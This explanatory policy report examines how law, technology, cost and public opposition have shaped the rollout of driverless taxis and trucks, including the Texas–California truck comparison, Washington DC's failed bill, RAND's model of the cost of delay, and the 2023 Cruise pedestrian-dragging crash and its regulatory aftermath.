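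Any such standard faces the same difficulty as the rule on "reasonable" speed. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that federal law requires vehicle standards to be objective, and that a manufacturer must be able to establish in advance that its vehicle complies. An objective test might put a fire engine across two lanes of a track, with its lights flashing and six cones behind it, and require the car to stop at least 30 metres away. Every laboratory could repeat that test. But a developer could tune its software to pass it, and the car might still drive over a fire hose on a dark street where the crew hadn't had time to put out cones. Varying the scene would make the test more realistic, but it would also make it harder for a manufacturer to be sure that its vehicle would pass.

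Under California's 2026 rules, emergency officials can send an autonomous vehicle company the electronic boundary of an incident. Cars inside must leave and no others may enter, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. This is the clearest example so far of a government rewriting a road instruction so that machines can't misread it. But someone has to draw the boundary, and the first crew at a fire will have more urgent work. Until the message arrives, the car has to recognise the emergency from the lights, the smoke and the people in the road.

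## Do places with permissive laws get driverless vehicles sooner?

Permissive laws help, but they don't reliably bring driverless vehicles sooner. Among the places that allowed driverless vehicles early, some had a public service within two years, some waited ten, and others still had none at the end of 2025. The law has made the clearest difference for heavy trucks. Texas has driverless freight, while California, which barred heavy autonomous vehicles until April 2026, has only begun testing.

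### Ten places compared

In this table, the legal date is the year a government expressly allowed vehicles with nobody ready to drive. The service date is the year members of the public could first ride in one, free or paid.

| Place | Driverless operation lawful | First public service | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2018 | 2020 | 2 years |
| Texas | 2017 | 2022 | 5 years |
| California (light vehicles) | 2018 | 2022 | 4 years |
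| Nebraska | 2018 | None by end of 2025 | Over 7 years |
| New York | Not yet | None | – |
| Washington DC | Not yet | None | – |
| Germany | 2021 | None by end of 2025 | Over 4 years |
| UK | Act passed 2024, full scheme due 2027 | None by end of 2025 | – |
| Japan | 2023 | 2023 | Under 2 months |
| Wuhan, China | 2022 | 2022 | Almost none |

More permissive American states didn't always get driverless vehicles sooner. Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in early 2022 and in Austin at the end of that year, although California required several special permits and Texas required none. Florida dropped its requirement for a person in the vehicle in 2016, but Waymo didn't open in Miami until January 2026.

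Long gaps between legal permission and public service suggest that technology or cost is causing the delay. In Arizona, Waymo had cars on the road near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat in late 2017, a few months before the governor's order expressly allowed them. Waymo then took almost three years to open the service to the public, even though the state government was eager to have it. Nebraska's law is also permissive, and the Omaha area has nearly a million people, but the robotaxi companies went to bigger cities first.

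New York and Washington are different because a company with a working service elsewhere wants to enter. Waymo announced in March 2025 that it planned to carry riders in Washington in 2026. In June 2026, Waymo was still making its case to residents in *Navigating the Future* (2026), an article in a local newspaper, while it waited for the council's approval. The law is much more likely to be the cause of the delay here, since Waymo was opening in other cities at the time.

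A short gap between legal permission and the start of service is harder to interpret. Wuhan gave Baidu a permit for fully driverless taxis in August 2022, and the service started almost at once. The dates would be the same whether Baidu had been ready long before and had to wait, or the city issued the permit only when Baidu was ready. A government that legislates years ahead of the technology, as Germany did, will have a long gap even if its law never delayed anyone.

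Japan's gap is short mainly because its first service was modest. In May 2023 the town of Eiheiji began running small electric carts along about two kilometres of a former railway line, at up to 12 km/h. The service is useful in a town with few bus drivers, but it doesn't show that Japan was ahead of Arizona.

### China's city permits

China's driverless services grew out of local permits, while the national traffic law still assumed a human driver. Cities set up pilot zones and licensed companies to operate in them, often in stages, first with a safety driver, then with an employee in another seat, and finally with no staff on board. Shenzhen went further in August 2022 with a city regulation on automated vehicles, which allowed vehicles without a driver only in areas the city designated.

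National rules came later, starting in November 2023, when several ministries began a pilot programme for approving Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* (Huang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the government was moving a mandatory national safety standard for both levels through its approval process. Suppliers told the publication that the Chinese standard and the American changes to steering-wheel rules could speed up commercial services. With a single standard, manufacturers would not have to meet each city's technical requirements separately, though cities would presumably still decide where the cars may run.

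An outdated national law therefore didn't prevent Baidu from building one of the world's two largest driverless services, because local officials could make exceptions. The law may still have limited where the service could go, since a company with permission to operate in one district of a city can't carry passengers outside it without further permission.

### Why this isn't an experiment

Companies choose where to launch partly for reasons that have nothing to do with law, so comparing places is not like running an experiment that assigns permissive laws at random. Phoenix has wide roads and little rain. San Francisco has steep hills and strict regulators, but it also has many people who pay for taxis, and it is close to Waymo's headquarters. If driverless cars arrive first in sunny states with permissive laws, the weather may be part of the reason.

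Companies' plans can also influence which states pass driverless laws. A state is most likely to pass one when a developer asks for it, and a developer is most likely to ask where it already wants to operate. The law would then come before the launch even if it had little influence on the company's choice of state.

A third problem is that permissive laws can move vehicles from one place to another. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company had refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber took the cars by lorry to Arizona, whose governor had publicly welcomed the company. The move gave Arizona test cars sooner and delayed them in California, without changing the number in the country. Comparing the two states would therefore overstate how much the law affected the technology's progress.

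No published econometric study seems to have isolated the effect of state law on driverless services, and such a study would be hard to do well. Economists would normally follow many states before and after they changed their laws. Many states have changed theirs, but Waymo alone made most of the decisions about where to launch, and its cities aren't independent observations because they all depend on the same software, factory and budget. A researcher would also need to know when a company would have entered each state under a different law, and companies don't publish that.

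### Trucks in Texas and California

Driverless trucks in Texas and California offer the closest thing to a natural experiment. Texas expressly allowed driverless vehicles of any size in 2017, while California's rules covered cars but excluded heavy trucks. Federal vehicle standards are the same in both states, and some of the same companies want to operate in both.

California's legislature also passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human safety operator in heavy autonomous trucks, but the governor vetoed both.

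Riquelmy notes in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that Aurora, which has hauled driverless freight in Texas since spring 2025, has shown that it can complete a 1,000-mile driverless run. California had no driverless freight in the same period and could not have had any.

California fell behind Texas in driverless trucks, where the two states' laws differed most, but not in robotaxis. This helps to rule out the explanations that California is simply a worse place for automated driving or that its officials delayed every kind of driverless vehicle, since either should have held back its robotaxis too.

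The comparison is still imperfect because Texas has long, fairly flat highways between large freight centres, and developers might have started there under any law. Good taxi demand in San Francisco also isn't evidence about freight. And permission alone hasn't brought driverless trucks to most of the other states that allow them. According to Trucking Dive, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group, names the southern United States as a top area for expansion because of state rules. The group lobbies for permissive rules and so has an interest in stressing them, but Aurora's routes fit the claim.

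California's ban on autonomous trucks lasted about a decade but probably delayed driverless freight by much less, because Aurora's trucks weren't ready for driverless service even in Texas until 2025. Lifting the ban in 2018 would have let companies learn California's roads earlier, including its mountain passes and crowded port routes, but it would not have produced driverless trucks that year. A reasonable guess is that the ban will have delayed the first driverless freight in California by one to three years.

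### California's new truck permits

The rule change alone took about 20 months. The California DMV released its first draft on 30 August 2024 and got final approval on 28 April 2026, according to its *Autonomous vehicle milestones*. The process included a public hearing and several rounds of comment. The original driverless rules took longer, about 26 months from the first draft in December 2015 to approval in February 2018.

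On 13 August 2026, Kodiak received a California permit to test heavy trucks, provided a safety driver is aboard (AutoTechInsight, *Kodiak AI receives California DMV permit to test heavy-duty autonomous vehicles*). Aurora was also among the first companies to receive approval (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). Kodiak's chief executive called the new rules "a major unlock for freight innovation." Although Kodiak is based in California, for years it had to develop its trucks mostly in other states.

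Twenty trucks each driving 400 miles a day would cover the required million test miles in about four months. The DMV must also judge the company's safety case, so driverless deliveries are unlikely before 2027.

The new rules also let universities and public bodies run automated transit vehicles of up to 14,001 pounds, the California DMV announced. This gives small driverless buses their first route to approval, but private companies can't use it to run their own shuttles.

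### The Teamsters' lawsuit

A lawsuit could still bring back the ban. On 5 August 2026 the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sued the DMV in Alameda County. Teamsters California (2026) argue that the agency avoided a required study of the new rules' economic effects. California requires such a study for any rule with costs or benefits above $50 million in its first year, and the DMV had estimated the cost at $5.8 million. According to Riquelmy, the union estimates direct costs of almost $288 million in the first year, or nearly $576 million with indirect costs.

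The two estimates are so far apart partly because the union counts what companies would spend on entering California, including buildings, trucks, test drivers and technicians, although many people would call such spending an investment. The expected spending also supports the view that the ban was keeping companies out, but the union needs to prove more than $50 million, so it has a reason to choose generous assumptions.

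The union's stronger complaint is that driverless trucks could eventually eliminate more than 200,000 driving jobs in California. The DMV said its rules were unlikely to eliminate any. Both could be right over different periods. A few dozen test trucks with safety drivers won't replace anybody in the first year, but companies are developing these trucks largely to save the cost of a driver.

The union has asked the court to set the rules aside, which would presumably restore the ban until the DMV completed its study. Popa points out that the state issued its first truck permits within days of the lawsuit. DiFeliciantonio (2026) writes in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* that the state's next governor may have to balance workers' concerns against a priority of the tech industry. As a candidate for governor, Xavier Becerra promised to reverse the heavy-truck rules if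 elected. R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) calls the lawsuit obstructionist and contrasts it with the union's history of adapting to new technology. That criticism doesn't address the legal question of whether the agency followed the right procedure.

### Washington's limits on a taxi with no driver

Some legal obstacles exist because lawmakers never imagined a vehicle without a driver, while others were written specifically to limit such vehicles. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a legislature would pass the rule again today. Few legislators would require a foot brake in a vehicle that no person can drive, but many would vote to limit the number of robotaxis.

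Washington DC nearly replaced the first kind of obstacle with the second. In May 2026, Charles Allen, who chairs the city council's transportation committee, introduced a bill to allow commercial driverless services. He published a revised version in November, after a ten-hour hearing in July with more than 80 witnesses. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) compares the two versions.

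The bill would have made the operating company the legal driver of a driverless vehicle in Washington. It would have presumed that the automated system was in control if it had been active in the 30 seconds before a crash. It would also have set deadlines for the transport department to decide on applications, and an application would have counted as approved if the department missed its deadline.

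The revised bill limited each company to 200 vehicles and the whole city to 800. The original bill let the transport department raise the cap, but the revised one required a new law to do so. Waymo has about 4,500 vehicles, or roughly 300 per city, so the cap was below its average. Rogers estimates that a third or more of a fleet may be charging, being cleaned or under repair at any time, which would leave at most about 133 of a company's 200 cars on the road.

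The labour terms would have given human rideshare drivers, and independent contractors who maintain the robotaxis or their chargers, the right to organise and bargain collectively. According to Rogers, no other city has tried to connect the two. For the first three years, a quarter of the fee revenue left after administrative costs would have gone to retraining displaced rideshare drivers. The city could also have limited remote staff's hours and set the number of vehicles each person could assist.

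Other changes made entry cheaper. Under the first version, a company had to pay $1 million to apply and $5 million for a permit. Under the second, a company with 200 vehicles would have paid $15,000 to apply and $150,000 in vehicle fees. The revision also halved the charge per mile to 7.5 cents, which would have cut the yearly charge for a taxi driving 60,000 miles from $9,000 to $4,500.

The service would still have been slow to start. The law needed money in the city budget, the mayor's signature and a 30-day review by Congress. The transport department would then have had 225 days to open applications for commercial service. A company would also have needed at least 90 days and 75,000 miles of driverless testing in the city. Ten cars could cover that distance in 90 days by driving about 83 miles a day each. Rogers thought paid service was unlikely before 2028.

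Despite the concessions, the committee killed the bill on 12 November 2026 (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). The debate was about lost jobs and public safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). Janeese Lewis George, a council member who was then expected to become the next mayor, had already opposed legalising the cars that year. She argued that the city faced a jobs crisis and that rushing was irresponsible when AI was likely to displace workers (quoted in Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *JLG*).

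Washington's existing law assumes a human driver, and that assumption legally keeps Waymo out. But when the council voted on a detailed replacement, it declined to adopt it. Since that vote, a political decision explains Waymo's exclusion better than the law's old wording does.

### Would driverless vehicles spread slowly anyway?

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the best general argument that law isn't the main cause. They treat inventing AI methods, building useful products and getting those products adopted as separate steps. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, and the wider economic effects of AI to take decades. A driverless car company can't release an unreliable product and improve it in response to complaints, as a chatbot company can, because its cars could hit people.

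Waymo's history fits this fairly well. Google began the project in 2009, the first public driverless service opened in 2020, and Waymo reached 15 cities in 2026. It spent few of those years waiting for a legislature. For much of that time, its cars could handle most streets on most days, but a taxi without a driver also has to handle the remaining streets and days.

The more recent growth fits less well, because Waymo's paid rides grew about tenfold in less than two years. Adoption can apparently be quick once a system is reliable enough and the company has permission. In a city where Waymo is ready to start service, a ban could therefore prevent many rides within a year or two.

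In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also count regulation among the reasons for slow adoption, so they partly accept the legal explanation. They dispute that better technology, or the removal of a single barrier, would make the rest of society adapt at the same speed. An operator still needs depots, trained staff, insurers and the confidence of the fire brigade.

### Cost and public opposition

The companies that gave up are the best evidence that cost holds back driverless vehicles. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen funded, was running cars without safety drivers in Miami and Austin in 2022, and Florida and Texas both allowed a commercial service. Its owners closed it that October. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless vehicles at scale were still "a long way off". GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise and then stopped funding its robotaxis, citing the time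 and money needed to expand and growing competition.

Permissive laws may not be enough to bring driverless taxis to a smaller city. Suppose each car in service earns $300 a day in fares and costs $200 a day to run, including cleaning, charging, repairs and the price of the car. That leaves $36,500 per car each year to cover fixed costs. If the depot, local staff, mapping and management cost $5 million a year, the company needs about 137 cars in service to break even. A city with only enough demand for 50 cars wouldn't get a service, even if its laws allowed one.

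On the same figures, a company with about 133 cars in service under Washington's proposed cap would have fallen just short. The numbers are invented, so that result is a coincidence, but a limit on fleet size can decide whether a service opens at all, because it prevents the company from spreading its fixed costs over more cars.

Cost can't explain why Waymo is absent from New York, which has more taxi passengers than any other American city, though it is a much better explanation for Waymo's absence from Omaha.

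The Teamsters union argues that people who share the road with a driverless truck, or lose work to one, deserve a say before it arrives. It cites a poll in which four in five California voters wanted a human safety operator in every self-driving truck and delivery vehicle. The union is campaigning for that rule, so it isn't a neutral source, but the poll result is consistent with a 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring association, in which only 13% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them.

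*Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that the dispute over driverless trucks is growing as they move from testing to deployment. The industry says the trucks would save lives and ease a shortage of drivers, while critics say they would be dangerous and take jobs. Opposition may increase as the technology improves, because better crash statistics wouldn't address the concern about jobs, and a working truck threatens jobs more than a prototype does.

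Public opposition doesn't always reduce demand for driverless taxis. Waymo's rides in San Francisco grew despite protests, and a minority of enthusiastic passengers can fill a fleet. Opposition matters more in legislatures and city councils, because people who would never ride in a driverless taxi also vote. If opposition keeps a legislature from acting, the old law stays in place, so it's easy to mistake the opposition for a problem of outdated law.

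### Which date came last?

The three-date test identifies whether the technology, the law or the business was ready last. For Aurora's first service in Texas, it was the technology. The state had allowed driverless trucks since 2017, and Aurora postponed its launch to finish its own safety validation. The federal warning-triangle rule didn't stop the launch. In California, the law will probably be ready last for Aurora, but it will probably have delayed the company for much less time than the ban has been in place.

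Federal permission to charge was the last thing Zoox needed before it could offer paid rides. The company was already giving free rides while it waited, so it evidently considered its technology ready, though outsiders can't check that. When the business became viable depends on the standard used. A hundred or so taxis are unlikely to cover the cost of designing and building them, but Amazon was willing to fund the service anyway. Zoox could also have avoided the wait by starting with ordinary cars converted to drive themselves.

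In Germany, the law was in place before the technology or the business was ready. The driverless law took effect in July 2021, and the detailed regulation followed a year later. In November 2022 the federal vehicle authority approved a driverless parking system from Bosch and Mercedes-Benz for a garage at Stuttgart airport, so the approval procedure worked at least for a slow and simple use. Volkswagen had planned to use Argo's system for a ride service in Hamburg, but Argo closed and Volkswagen had to start again with Mobileye. Volkswagen's vehicles in Hamburg still carried safety drivers in 2025.

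German law may still have contributed, because the cost of technical supervisors and area approvals matters most for a small first fleet. But Waymo had the technology and didn't try to enter Germany in those years either, probably because its large home market, where it could expand without new type approvals, was more attractive.

New York still bans driverless taxis, so the law will be the last obstacle to fall if the technology and the business case are already in place. The business case looks good, and the main doubt about the technology is winter. Waymo's first winter of public service in Denver, in 2026–27, should make it clearer whether its taxis can keep running in snow. If they can, the ban will be the most likely reason New York has no driverless taxis. If they often have to stop, New York could still have a service for most of the year, and its legislature would have to decide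 whether that was good enough.

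## Is the delay a cost or a safeguard?

Whether delaying driverless vehicles causes or prevents deaths depends on whether they drive more safely than the people they would replace. So far the effect can't be large either way in the United States, because driverless fleets do a tiny fraction of the country's driving. Delay would matter far more if these fleets were ready to do a tenth of it.

### RAND's case for starting early

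The best-known argument that waiting leads to more deaths comes from *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a research institute. It compared two policies. One allowed sales of automated cars as soon as they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other delayed sales until they were 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) estimates how many people would die on the roads each year with and without automated cars. The user supplies the assumptions, including how fast travel grows, whether human driving gets safer, how quickly automated cars spread, and how safe they are at first and later. The model doesn't predict any of these.

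*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios that RAND ran. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of American driving after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which go on sale in 2040. Buyers adopt these faster, so the cars account for 80% of driving after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. The 20-year wait therefore results in about 520,000 more deaths.

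Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that releasing autonomous cars early saved more lives over 30 years under every combination of conditions Kalra and Groves modeled, and over 15 years under nearly all of them. Cars that are only 10% safer than human drivers save few people by themselves. Much of the estimated gain depends on the assumption that cars improve by driving, so a wide release produces nearly perfect cars sooner. Kalra and Groves accepted that waiting could save about as many lives if cars improved quickly without a wide release, but they thought this implausible.

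Kalra's husband was then president of Nuro, the delivery-vehicle company. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the work.

### What has happened since 2017

Nobody had a driverless car to sell to the public in 2020, so the first scenario was never possible. In January 2026, most Americans had still never ridden in an autonomous vehicle or even seen one, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026).

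The assumption about learning has also held up poorly. Waymo reached roughly 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers with a few thousand taxis and no sales to the public. Rapid improvement before wide release now looks quite plausible, at least for taxis on mapped city streets. Waymo's history supports a middle course that RAND's two policies left out, in which a company learns with a small professional fleet. Because Waymo had to carry the public to improve this much, its history doesn't support keeping driverless cars off the road until they are nearly perfect.

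A regulator also couldn't have applied the 10% threshold to deaths before autonomous cars were in wide use. Showing that a fleet's death rate is 10% below the human rate would take more than 20 billion miles of driving, at least 70 times what Waymo had driven by June 2026.

Human driving has meanwhile become somewhat safer. Road deaths fell from 39,254 in 2024 to an estimated 36,640 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, and fell another 4.3% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. If the decline continues, automated cars will have fewer deaths to prevent.

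### What one year of delay costs

A simple formula gives the number of deaths that a system would prevent in a year:

*annual road deaths × share of miles the system drives × reduction in fatal crashes*

With 40,000 deaths a year, a 1% share and an 80% reduction, a one-year delay leads to 320 more deaths, or 293 with the 2025 death count. The table uses the 2025 count and shows lives saved per year. Negative numbers mean extra deaths.

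| Share of miles | 20% more fatal crashes | 10% fewer | 40% fewer | 80% fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −7 | 4 | 15 | 29 |
| 1% | −73 | 37 | 147 | 293 |
| 10% | −733 | 366 | 1,466 | 2,931 |

No current autonomous fleet comes close to driving even 1% of US miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) reports a 2025 death rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles, which implies about 3.3 trillion miles of driving. One per cent of that is 33 billion miles a year, more than a hundred times Waymo's entire driverless mileage up to June 2026.

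The reduction is uncertain too. The 80% figure is based on injury crashes, because Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to measure its effect on deaths. A company with no public safety record could even increase fatal crashes, the outcome shown in one column of the table.

Suppose New York's ban keeps out 2,000 taxis that would each drive 60,000 miles a year. At the national fatality rate, about 1.3 people would die over that distance, so taxis that were 80% safer would save about one life a year. They would also prevent about 370 injury crashes a year if Waymo's record in its present cities held in New York. The formula may slightly understate the benefit, because a safer car can also avoid collisions that another driver would have caused. But if Waymo ran the same taxis in other cities instead, the ban would cause few additional deaths nationally.

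A delay to the whole technology could lead to many more deaths than the formula suggests, because it can push back the lives saved in every later year. Suppose automated cars would do 80% of the driving in 2070 and be 90% safer, with deaths otherwise at the 2025 level. They would save about 26,000 lives that year. If they start a year late and never catch up, each year's savings arrive a year later, and the total saved by the end of 2070 is about 26,000 lower. RAND's large numbers come from delays of this kind. A rule that holds up one company in one city rarely delays the whole technology.

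### What happened in the Cruise crash

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks companies have removed human safety drivers too early. His main example is Cruise. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) begins with an earlier crash that was a warning sign. On 17 August 2023, a week after California let Cruise charge the public for driverless rides in San Francisco, one of its taxis failed to give way to a fire engine with its lights and siren on, and the two collided. The DMV then had Cruise cut its fleet.

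At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, an empty Cruise taxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. As they accelerated, a woman stepped into the crossing on the far side of the junction, against her signal. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next few seconds from an investigation Cruise commissioned.

The taxi accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman walked across, because its software predicted that she would leave its lane in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crossing. Oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in the Nissan's lane. The software was tracking both her and the Nissan and predicted that their paths would meet, but it could not account for a collision between them.

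The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, and she landed in the taxi's lane about 21 feet ahead of it. The taxi could have avoided her by braking immediately, but it took about half a second to start braking. It hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped.

By then the software was no longer tracking her. It classified the crash as a side impact, which it was programmed to handle by pulling over out of traffic. A twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped early only because its wheels were slipping. A side camera showed her legs throughout. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already moving.

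Koopman suspects Cruise chose this response because so many people had complained about its stalled cars blocking traffic, though the investigators gave no reason for the design. If he is right, pressure to clear the road quickly made the injuries worse.

### How Cruise lost its permits

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the time the company briefed regulators the next day. Cruise showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging. Accounts differ on what the DMV saw. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage ended at the first stop and that Cruise didn't disclose further movement. Cruise's investigators blamed a poor internet connection, though they also found that staff had decided to play the video without explaining it.

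The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, on the grounds that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operation everywhere.

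Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first two crash reports to NHTSA. It later admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

### What an average can hide

Koopman accepts that another serious crash is inevitable and that a crash isn't by itself a reason to stop development, but he worries that software can fail in ways that people don't. After a Cruise car drove away with someone trapped beneath it, the company's own technical investigators conceded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have stopped to check. A crash rate would include this as one injury crash, started by a human driver, without showing what the Cruise car did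 next.

The total can also fall while harm shifts from one group of road users to another, and the formula for the cost of delay wouldn't detect that shift. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the example of fewer deaths in vehicles but more among cyclists, which the public might reject even if total deaths fell. Waymo's record shows no such shift, since its crashes with pedestrians and cyclists are also much rarer than human drivers'.

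A software fault can also endanger more people than one bad human driver, because it is present in every car that runs the same version. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 driverless systems and estimated that all of them had the defect. Cruise expected a crash similar to the pedestrian accident that preceded the recall once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to TFLcar's *Cruise Launches Recall for 950 Robotaxis After Pedestrian Accident*. At 1% of American driving, that rate would mean between 330 and 3,300 such crashes a year.

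Cruise could also fix every car with one software update, which it said would have kept the taxi still after the first stop. Millions of human drivers can't be corrected all at once. Shared software is therefore a better argument for expanding gradually than for keeping the cars off the road, because a company needs some cars on the road to find rare faults before it expands.

Early harm can also set the technology back. Kalra herself warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right time to start was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Cruise's history partly supports her. The company never recovered from its crash, although GM (2024) cited the cost of expanding when it stopped funding the robotaxis. But Waymo kept its permits and kept growing quickly, so the damage fell mostly on Cruise. Koopman argues that Cruise's failure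 to disclose the dragging hurt the business more than the crash did.

### Keeping a person aboard on purpose

A safety driver could have prevented the dragging, and might have braked before the taxi hit the woman. Some lawmakers want to keep a person on certain vehicles permanently. The BUILD America 250 Act, a highway funding bill in the House of Representatives, would require a human operator on automated commercial vehicles that mainly carry children, such as school buses, or that carry hazardous materials. That requirement would be deliberate, whereas the warning-triangle rule was written on the assumption that a driver would be present.

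The operator would only have to be inside the vehicle, whereas a Level 3 truck would need someone in the driver's seat, according to Holland & Knight (2026). That suggests the bill's operator requirement is meant to cover more than driving. Somebody has to get young children out of a burning bus, stop a fight, or notice that a six-year-old has got off at the wrong stop. On a tanker, a person can keep bystanders away from a leak and tell firefighters what the truck is carrying.

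Representative García proposed extending the requirement to public transport and long-distance coaches, unless a bus testing facility found that no operator was needed. The American Bus Association lists the tasks that the facility would have considered, including helping disabled passengers, carrying out inspections, and dealing with emergencies and unruly passengers. The committee didn't adopt the amendment.

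The main objection is cost, since a school district that must still pay someone to ride on every bus has little reason to buy automated ones. School buses are already among the safest vehicles on the road, so better driving would prevent few deaths. A trained attendant without a commercial driving licence might do the job just as well and be easier to hire. The rule is harder to justify for hazardous loads, because it puts a person in the cab of the truck most likely to burn, and the truck could send firefighters the details of its load electronically.

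For other trucks, the bill would override state laws that require a human driver in Level 4 and Level 5 commercial vehicles, according to Rep. Fong's office. The office cites a projected shortage of more than 160,000 truck drivers by 2030. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a national safety standard. Manufacturers would have to make a safety case showing that a truck was at least as safe as one with a human driver.

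None of this is law. The House transportation committee approved the bill in May 2026 (CCJ, *House committee okays highway bill in marathon session*). The full House hadn't voted on it by early November and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress in January, according to Davis (2026) in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*. Congress has instead extended the existing highway programmes to 11 December (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026) doesn't include the bill in its list of year-end priorities. The bill may still matter, because Rick Larsen, the Democrat who will lead the committee from January, wants to use it as the starting point for a new one. Davis, who writes for a transport campaign group, wants him to start again.

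### Four ways to permit a little at a time

Governments have options between a ban and unlimited use. They can cap the number of vehicles, grant permits in stages, require companies to report crashes, or ask for a safety case before launch.

A cap limits the harm from a bad system without anyone having to know in advance that it is bad. If 2,500 vehicles, the federal limit for an exemption, each drove 60,000 miles a year, they would cover 150 million miles. Human drivers would have between one and two deaths over that distance. A fleet twice as deadly would cause one or two extra deaths a year, and a fleet 80% safer would save about one life. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) calculated that a fleet would need 275 million miles to show that its death rate was no worse than the human one, which this fleet would cover in less than two years. If the results showed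 that the fleet was safer, keeping the cap would prevent a larger fleet from saving more lives.

Staged permits work only if a company has to prove it is safe before it moves up. Cruise passed every stage in California. San Francisco had asked the CPUC to make companies meet safety requirements before they expanded there, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), but the CPUC let Cruise expand anyway. The stages did help when the DMV restricted Cruise, because it could send the company back to testing with safety drivers instead of banning it outright. The DMV took a similar intermediate step in 2026 when it barred Waymo from freeways.

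Crash reports can reveal a fault that nobody predicted, but only after it has caused a crash. Two mandatory reports helped prompt NHTSA's investigation of how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. But the Cruise case showed how easily a company can leave the most important fact out of a report. A $500,000 payment is a weak deterrent for a business on which GM spent more than $10 billion, so regulators also need direct access to video and vehicle data.

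Only a safety case makes a company look for dangerous situations before the public encounters them. How well it works depends heavily on who decides which situations to consider. After the crash, Cruise staff called the sequence of events an "insane hypothetical", so a safety case they wrote alone might well have omitted it. Outside reviewers would have been more likely to ask what the car does when it loses track of someone it has just hit.

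The methods work best together, since a safety case can justify a small first fleet and crash data can justify a larger one. NHTSA's exemption for Zoox combines several of them, but it doesn't specify how many miles or how few crashes would be enough for the agency to loosen its conditions. Without such a threshold, an agency could keep its limits long after the evidence supported lifting them, or lift them too soon.
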